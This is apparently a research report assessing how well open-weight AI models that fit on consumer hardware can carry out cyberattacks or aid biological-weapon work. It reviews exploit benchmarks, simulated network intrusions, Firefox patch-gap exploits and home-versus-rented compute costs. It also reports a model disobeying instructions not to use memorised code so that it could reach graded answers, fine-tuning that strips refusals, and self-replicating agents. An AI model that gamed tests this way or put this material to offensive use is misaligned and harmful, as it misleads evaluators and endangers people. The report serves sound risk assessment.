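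Tuning probably explains only part of the change, because the new index is also harder. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that its maker keeps private, the best downloadable model scored 28 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where an agent carries out scientific research tasks at a command line, the best downloadable model scored 13 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. Most open-weight models scored below 10 percent. The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench-Science than on the private coding test, whereas tuning alone should make it widest on the private test.

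Long tasks magnify small differences between models. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such tasks, and a model that is right 95 percent of the time finishes 0.6 percent. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually milder, but it still helps explain why two models can perform similarly on short questions and very differently as agents.

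Long tasks also need more memory than Epoch AI's study allowed for. The study assumed texts of 8,000 tokens, but Qwen3.8 27B writes about 110,000 per task on version 5. If all those tokens stayed in context, a model shaped like the example in the first section would need 29 GB of cache at 16 bits, which is more than an RTX 5090 has to spare. The text would fit only if the cache were compressed to 8 bits. Speed is less of a problem, because the card's bandwidth would allow the model to write 110,000 tokens in about 15 minutes.

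Better training alone may never let a small model match frontier models on broad knowledge, for the reasons in the previous section. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, Qwen3.8 27B scored −6 and MiniCPM5 15B scored −2. A model can also raise its score by declining to guess, so MiniCPM5 doesn't necessarily know more than the larger Qwen model.

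People who work with these models every day notice differences that benchmark averages miss. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but the researchers prefer Fable for their own work. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the software around the model.

A model's unreliability matters less when its results are easy to check. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. On a home computer, the extra attempts require only time and electricity. Unless a failed attempt alerts the defender, repeated attempts are therefore useful for tasks such as breaking into a computer system, where the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

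## How well can models within reach of consumers carry out cyberattacks?

The strongest open-weight models can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks, and one of them has completed an attack on a small simulated company network without human help. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that need a server or a desktop with 512 GB of memory. GLM-5.3 Flash, which fits in 256 GB at 4 bits per weight, has also built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser. There is hardly any evidence about models that fit on gaming graphics cards or ordinary laptops.

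A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. Finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and moving from one computer to another across a network are different skills. A model can be good at one and poor at another, so it matters which skill a test measures.

### Large models in the summer of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. The first part of the comparison uses 70 short tasks. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every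 level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

The second part is a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence by itself, using at most 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and then stalled around step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking. AISI puts less weight on this part because AISI has fewer test networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking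 skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for every one with Claude, although extra attempts don't help much if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

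The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). On a set of difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average in a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. That success shows that Kimi K3 can finish, but ten attempts are too few to pin down how often, and its true success rate could be anything from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small,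 weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

"Weakly defended" is an important qualification because the simulated network has no human defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The designers also made sure a path to the goal exists.

### GLM-5.3's jump in writing exploits

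GLM-5.3 needs no more memory than GLM-5.2 but is far better at writing exploits. The clearest measurements come from ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and writes the most powerful exploit it can. Grading software runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for how much control it gains.

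Four parties have published scores: Z.ai, CAISI, the UK institute and Japan's AI safety institute. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports the Japanese results and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3. The other scores come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and its joint work with the UK institute on Kimi K3. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

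| Model | Z.ai | CAISI, alone or with UK AISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 21 to 24 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 38 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | about 61 | 52 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78 | – | – |

CAISI's figure is higher at least partly because it gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each flaw and kept the best. Otherwise the evaluators agree closely, so Z.ai did not inflate its score.

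The change was bigger at the highest level of control than on average. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached that level, the top of five, on 8 of the 41 flaws, while Opus 4.8 reached it on one and GLM-5.2 on none. On seven of the eight, GLM-5.3 could make the program run any code it chose. In the joint American and British test, Kimi K3, which had beaten GLM-5.2 only a few weeks earlier, never did this, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average.

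In the first run by Japan's institute, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent, well below GLM-5.2, because on 32 of the 41 tasks it never called the tool that submits an exploit for grading. The institute then changed three settings that control how the testing software handles the model's reasoning, such as whether it sends earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. With the same weights, the score rose to 52 percent. A low score from a single run with unchecked settings is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

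The institute had also tested GLM-5.2 and reported on 2 October that the spread of advanced exploit writing to open-weight models was limited. It withdrew that finding four weeks later. GLM-5.3's weights had already been public since August when the first report came out.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish, and had offered it only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Both failed more than 85 percent of the time, but an attacker loses little from failed attempts when they run on the attacker's own copy of the software.

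Anthropic is not a neutral judge of GLM-5.3, because it competes with Z.ai and has accused that company of distilling Claude. But Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, which has no such stake, published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos 5 solved 247 tasks to its 130, according to eWeek.

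### Long attacks, and answers from memory

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a broader task than writing an exploit for a flaw that someone has already pointed out. The model had to plan and carry out whole attacks in 13 simulated scenarios modelled on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. It recovered from failed approaches and coordinated work across several machines. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 remains behind the leading models. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

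Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. The model used code it had reconstructed from memory in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes this code provided an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Even when Irregular explicitly told it not to write out memorised code, GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer.

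This matters for reading the scores. A model that remembers the original program can notice that the tested version differs from it. A real undiscovered flaw sits in the original itself, so the same trick would not reveal it. Tests with planted flaws probably overstate how well GLM-5.3 finds new ones. (Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so the comparison between open and closed models may suffer less.)

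ExploitBench has a related weakness, because its 41 flaws are public and a model may have read the analyses, fixes or even the exploits during training. 日本時事新聞 reports two further warnings from Japan's institute. The tests run V8 alone, whereas a real browser surrounds it with other protections, so controlling V8 does not by itself give control of the computer. The grading also checks that an exploit worked, but not which flaw it used.

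A separate test by the code security company Semgrep suggests that GLM-5.3's progress was uneven. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* describes the test, in which models search code for flaws and Semgrep checks their findings.

| Model | Share of all flaws found | Share of reports that were right | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 83% | $0.23 |
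| GLM-5.3 | 14% | 82% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14% | 68% | $1.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 89% | $0.02 |

GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at writing exploits but found no more flaws. In Semgrep's test, GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8 at a seventh of the cost, while GLM-5.2 had already matched it at less than a quarter of the cost. These results aren't conclusive, since they come from a single company that sells tools for this kind of work.

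### The Firefox experiment

Researchers at Epoch AI avoided most of these problems by testing GLM-5.3 against software newer than the model. When developers fix a vulnerability in an open-source program, the corrected code often becomes public days before users receive the update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, a skilled attacker can use the fix to work out what the vulnerability was. This used to take considerable time and expertise.

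Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to find an exploit for each version of Firefox, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in as little as 12 hours. Each exploit would have let an attacker read files on a Firefox user's computer, including saved passwords, if the user just opened a web page.

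GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August, so the model could not have memorised these fixes in training. It also attacked the complete browser with its protections switched on, which ExploitBench does not require. This makes the experiment the strongest evidence so far that a downloadable model can attack software people use.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker's costs would depend on how much of that groundwork they had to repeat. With a working method, they could attack successive versions for about $1,000 per success. Starting from nothing would cost more, but perhaps much less than it cost a research team that has to document everything and keep its experiments away from the public.

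Lucky timing also helped the attacks. Those on the most recent versions needed a second vulnerability that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release, which should make future attacks of this kind harder.

GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 on the attempt. Ament and colleagues caution against taking much comfort from this, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They say Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better at this work, based on early benchmark results on Moonshot's site. Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights in early November. Ament and colleagues also don't claim that open-weight models favour attackers over defenders on balance. Defenders can use the same models, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source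 projects.

### The lag in cyber ability

The various tests imply different lags behind closed models.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
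| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's exploit attempts | Claude Mythos Preview, nearly | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | the leaders of that time | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which summarises an October analysis. Its index combines several cyber benchmarks the way the Epoch Capabilities Index combines general ones.

A lag of four to seven months fits all of these. That is about the same as the lag in general ability, so developers of open-weight models don't seem to be holding back in this field or to find it unusually hard. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025, so the gap may have narrowed, though Epoch AI's more recent figure makes that less certain.

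AISI warned in the summer that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated most of that jump in exploit writing by the end of August. It is less clear whether it did so in attacks on whole networks, because its score on Irregular's scenarios was a modest 3 out of 13, and those scenarios use different networks from AISI's.

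As with general ability, models that fit on smaller machines take longer to catch up.

### GLM-5.3 Flash on a 256 GB desktop

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits, the model fits on a 256 GB Mac Studio.

Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, which built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices for hosted use. If a copy running on a desktop computer can build a comparable attack, at least some serious exploit writing no longer requires a server.

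In Epoch AI's test, the larger GLM-5.3 failed to attack Chrome on a budget about 5,000 times as big. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic set an easier problem. Epoch AI required an attack on the current release of the whole browser, and an exploit for an older version or a single component would be much easier. A single success also shows only that the model can do the task, not how often it succeeds. A success rate across fifty such tasks would be far more informative than the price of completing one.

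### Laptops and gaming cards

GLM-5.3 Flash fits on a 128 GB laptop only at about 2 bits per weight. DeepSeek V4 Flash also fits at that size, but it did not score high on either of the two tests that include it.

*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tests models on ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in a practice system without help. V4 Flash did not achieve a full exploit in any of them. Semgrep's results are slightly more favorable. V4 Flash found less than half as many flaws as GLM-5.2, but its few reports were the most reliable in the table above, and finding each real flaw cost only two cents.

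Models in this class have improved quickly, so a failure in April is weak evidence of how the class performs in December. DeepSeek V3.2, from the generation before V4, made no material progress in Lebovic's scenarios even though it was one of the company's largest models. DeepSeek has since released V4.1 Flash, which is level with GLM-5.3 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. If its hacking has improved as much as its general ability, Lebovic's result for V4 Flash is already out of date.

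Lebovic also found that two open-weight models together can do better than either alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 tended to succeed in different scenarios, and taking the better result in each scenario matched Claude Opus 4.7. A full round with V4 Pro cost $3.57, compared with $129.24 for Opus. Both open-weight models are too large for a laptop, but the same approach works with smaller models. Someone who runs two models one after the other needs only enough memory for the larger, since the one not in use can stay on disk. Tests of individual models therefore understate what a patient owner of a small machine could do.

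There is even less evidence about models that fit on a gaming card with 24 or 32 GB of memory, because none of the evaluations above includes a result for a model that small. The government institutes choose the models most likely to lead the open-weight field. That makes sense if the aim is to know the worst case, but it leaves the models that run on most private users' hardware almost unexamined.

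General benchmarks don't settle how well consumer-sized models can hack, because their results conflict. In August, Qwen3.8 27B came within one point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. If hacking ability followed that score, a model on a gaming card could now match what AISI measured in GLM-5.2, which solved some expert-level tasks and got a third of the way through a simulated company network. But on version 5 of the index, which has more long tasks, the Qwen model was far behind the larger open-weight models. Attacks on networks are long tasks, so the second comparison is probably the better guide. A 27B model may well help with short, well-defined parts of an attack but fail to carry out a long one. This is a guess from indirect evidence, and a few days of testing could prove it wrong.

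### Full models and compressed copies

Most of the tests also differ from home use in the precision of the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight on data-centre graphics processors, because Z.ai seems to serve the model that way. It checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's scores in graduate-level science and competition mathematics, neither of which involves hacking. Irregular used the checkpoint that Z.ai released. Epoch AI ran its Firefox experiment through online services, and AISI used outside providers for the open-weight models.

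A 512 GB Mac Studio would run GLM-5.3 at 4 bits. None of these evaluations compares a 4-bit copy with the original on hacking tasks, so any estimate of the lost capability has to come from other kinds of work, where large models usually lose little at 4 bits. If the 4-bit copy made more failed tool calls, they would probably matter less in writing exploits than in working inside a defended network.

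There is much less evidence about 2-bit precision, which GLM-5.3 Flash needs to run on a 128 GB laptop, because the agent tests described earlier included no models larger than 11 billion parameters.

Software settings may matter as much as precision. GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent in a test by Japan's institute before anyone noticed that the testing software mishandled the model's reasoning. A hobbyist could easily make the same mistake without knowing that the model is capable of more, but a determined attacker would have the same reason as the institute to look for the fault.

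Speed would be a smaller obstacle. GLM-5.3 running on servers needed 12 to 48 hours for each version of Firefox. At half that speed, the same work would take one to four days, which is still less than the week that now passes between Firefox updates.

The missing experiment is to run GLM-5.3 Flash on all 41 ExploitBench tasks at 8, 4 and 2 bits. This would show directly how much of its exploit-writing ability remains when it is compressed to fit on a desktop or a laptop. It would not be expensive, since running GLM-5.3 on the same tasks cost Japan's institute about $679 and took 74 hours.

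## Could a model on a laptop help someone make a biological weapon?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that runs on a 128 GB laptop, outscores expert biologists on at least two written tests of laboratory knowledge. It is much less clear that such a model could enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. In the largest public trial so far, novices with the best closed models of mid-2025 completed that work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

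### What evaluators measure

Software can test an exploit by running it, but nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators therefore test models on parts of the task, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts.

| Ability | How evaluators test it | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | The model answers questions about biology | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
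| Troubleshooting | The model reads about a failed experiment and explains what went wrong | Noticing the problem in the first place |
| Planning | A novice writes a plan with the model's help, and experts grade it | Whether the plan would work |
| Help in the laboratory | Novices with and without AI attempt harmless laboratory tasks | Getting materials and equipment, and turning the result into a weapon |

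Most published scores are for written knowledge and troubleshooting, which are cheap to test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, produces several of the standard tests. Most of its questions list four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time would get only 26 percent of six-statement questions right, so a low expert score doesn't mean the experts know little.

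A high score also doesn't mean that a novice could use the model's information. The question's writer has already picked out the relevant details and put them in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's advice makes sense. Some of the work also requires manual skill that comes from practice.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

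Developers used to test open-weight models mainly by checking how often the released version refused harmful requests, although anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

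The study covers only gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI built the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, for machines with 16 GB of memory. The larger model is more capable, so its results are probably an upper limit for the smaller one.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for each domain.

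| | Biology | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Biology questions, exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and web browsing | 264 security puzzles, with a command line and web browsing |
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests | Small gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four in-house tests and worse on three; about equal on SecureBio's tests | Level or worse |
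| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. The model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even after practice aimed at that weakness. Having several copies answer the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

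There was less to gain in cyberattack, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent of attempts. Most failures came from weakness as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 reached the goal in the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. These results are now well out of date. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack.

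OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so the researchers concluded that it was below that level too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers expected the release to add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

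OpenAI was judging its own product, but its study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. The study may also make gpt-oss look safer than it is, because the training sets were small and the researchers did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of small increases in capability can add up to a dangerous level.

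### Open-weight models in 2026

Newer open-weight models score far above experts on SecureBio's tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with twelve others, including gpt-oss-120b. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so it would need about 250 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a download of about 1.56 TB, according to Forkast. That is too big for any single consumer machine. Scores are in percent.

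| Subject of the test | Experts | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
| Advanced research problems | 14.0 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 21.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 |

The lowest scores among the 13 models were 43 percent in molecular biology and 48 percent on the pathogen test, so gpt-oss-120b beat the experts on both. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied with Kimi K3 on the pathogen test. It should fit on a 128 GB laptop at about 2 bits per weight, though a 2-bit copy would probably score somewhat lower.

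GLM-5.2 had the highest virology score, 56 percent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

The US government's CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 in biology, but it measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. Publicly known ways around its refusals often made its answers less detailed. Neither the refusals nor this loss of detail offers much protection when a model runs at home. In Reflection AI's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 61 percent of high-risk biology requests, more than all but two of the other models, but OpenAI's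 researchers had already shown that further training can remove nearly all such refusals.

As with hacking, there is little evidence about models under 40 billion parameters, but Reflection AI's scores allow a rough guess. Kimi K3 has about ten times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Flash and scored 59 percent in molecular biology, compared with 48. If another tenfold reduction in size lowered the score by another 12 points, a 27B model would score about 36 percent, slightly above the experts' 33. This guess rests on only two models, and size is clearly not the only factor, since GLM-5.2 scored higher than the much larger Kimi K3 in virology.

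### What happens when novices try

Models can make novices much better at solving written and computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave a series of these problems to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. With AI they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they outscored experts who had no AI on three of four tests. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study was small, with ten people doing all the written tests.

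The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025 with many of the same models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus, with a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is a better guide to open-weight models than one with ordinary safeguards would be.

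| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the group with AI did get further. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

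The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the main comparison had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about a third of the time.

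The participants' experience suggests why the models' good test scores did not carry over to practical work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what to do with one's hands. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. In a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, the models often made mistakes that a novice was unlikely to notice.

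The trial's result is most informative about models that run at home. It can't be assumed to hold for the frontier models of late 2026, which are far more capable. A home model from February 2026 matched o3, one of the models in the trial, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so participants had help of roughly the quality that a gaming graphics card can now provide. The index measures general ability, though, and a home model stores fewer rare facts. But models have also improved at the kind of DNA work that held participants back. In a related computer exercise in Reflection AI's tests, 11 of the 13 open-weight models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts.

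Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half the participants could use only Beam for information, and the other half only Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points.

The trial had no comparison group without a model, so it can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Ten people are also too few to tell how often a result like the outlier's would occur, which could be in fewer than 1 percent of attempts or in more than 40 percent. That outlier matters more than the typical score of zero for a weapon that one capable person might make, but nobody tested whether the plan would have worked.

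### Does it matter that small models know less?

A small model's shortage of rare facts gives only weak protection, because the model can search for them. Web browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement when OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology. Further training on a narrow subject can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found this for specialised biology models whose developers had left certain data out of pretraining.

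But novices seem to lack practical skill more than facts. Everyone in the laboratory trial could search the internet, and 94 percent still failed to complete the core tasks. Giving a small model a library makes up for the facts it lacks, but it does not teach the user to handle living material or recognise a bad result. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

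The novice trials did not include people with laboratory training, so their reassuring results do not extend to this group. These people can already do the manual work, know which questions to ask, and are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. They may lack knowledge of a neighbouring speciality, but a model with search can supply it. A model on a laptop could therefore be a real help to them even if it knows much less than the best closed models.

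## Does it matter whether the model runs at home or on a rented server?

For someone planning a single attack, it mostly doesn't matter whether a model like GLM-5.3 fits on a laptop. Anyone with a payment card can rent a server large enough to run it, renting is cheaper and faster than buying a machine, and attackers who use hosted models have so far met little resistance. A model's size matters more when it has to run on a victim's computer, either as part of malicious software or as a copy that an AI agent has made of itself.

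### How long an attack would take at home

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text at home. On a desktop with 270 GB per second, a dense 27B model at 4 bits reads 13.5 GB from memory for each token, so it can produce at most 20 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters reads 1.5 GB per token and could reach 180 tokens a second. jyn cites a test of GLM-5.3 Flash that measured about 20 tokens a second on a machine costing about $6,000. jyn expected about 30 from a 256 GB Mac Studio, and perhaps 45 with better decoding software.

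The UK institute's simulated network attack allows each model 100 million tokens. An agent writes only a small fraction of the tokens it uses, because the software sends the model the whole text so far after every command, and all of it counts again. An agent that has built up 100,000 tokens of text and writes 500 more adds over 100,000 to the total. If the model had to write all 100 million tokens itself, it would take 58 days at 20 tokens a second.

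The price of a hosted run limits how many of its tokens the model could have written. AISI estimates that a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 costs about $85. Anthropic launched that model at $25 per million tokens written and $0.50 per million tokens reread from a cache. If all 100 million tokens were cached rereads, the run would cost $50. The other $35 would pay for at most about 1.4 million written tokens. The 27B model could write that many at home in about 20 hours.

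Reading is much faster than writing because the computer can process hundreds of input tokens each time it goes through the weights. Reading speed is therefore limited by arithmetic, not memory bandwidth. A 27B model needs roughly 54 billion operations per token, so a machine that performs 50 trillion a second reads about 900 tokens a second. At that rate, a few million tokens of new command output would take an hour or two. Earlier text adds almost no time if it is still in the key-value cache. If the machine has to discard the cache at every step, reprocessing everything adds at least 30 hours.

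So the run would take about a day at home, or up to two with the usual slowdown on long texts, and an attacker who isn't in a hurry could accept that delay. This estimate covers only the time needed to get through the tokens, and a 27B model might not complete the attack at all.

### Hosted models are cheaper

Few people would run a model at home to save money. AISI estimates that $6,000 pays for about 70 full runs with Opus 4.5, 130 with GLM-5.2 or 5,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models, fits on a $6,000 desktop. AISI warns that real computing costs may differ from the advertised prices behind these estimates.

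Suppose the desktop lasts three years and draws 200 watts, and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A day of use then costs about $5.50 for the machine and 80 cents for power, about five times the price of a full run with the hosted DeepSeek model. Someone who already owns the desktop pays only for the electricity.

Hosting companies can charge so little because they serve many customers at once. A home computer with one user reads 13.5 GB of weights to produce each token, while a server can read the same weights once and produce the next token for dozens of users. A home user can get part of this benefit by running several attempts at the same time, as long as the computer has enough memory for every attempt's cache.

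Renting a whole server costs more than buying tokens, but it's still cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) gives a price of $1 to $2 an hour for an A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. For $6,000, a customer could rent one continuously for four to eight months. At its bandwidth of about 2,000 GB per second, the 27B model could generate its 1.4 million tokens in under three hours. GLM-5.3 at 4 bits would fit on eight of the newer H100s, which rent for $20 to $32 an hour in total. The price of a 512 GB Mac Studio would cover 29 to 46 days of renting all eight.

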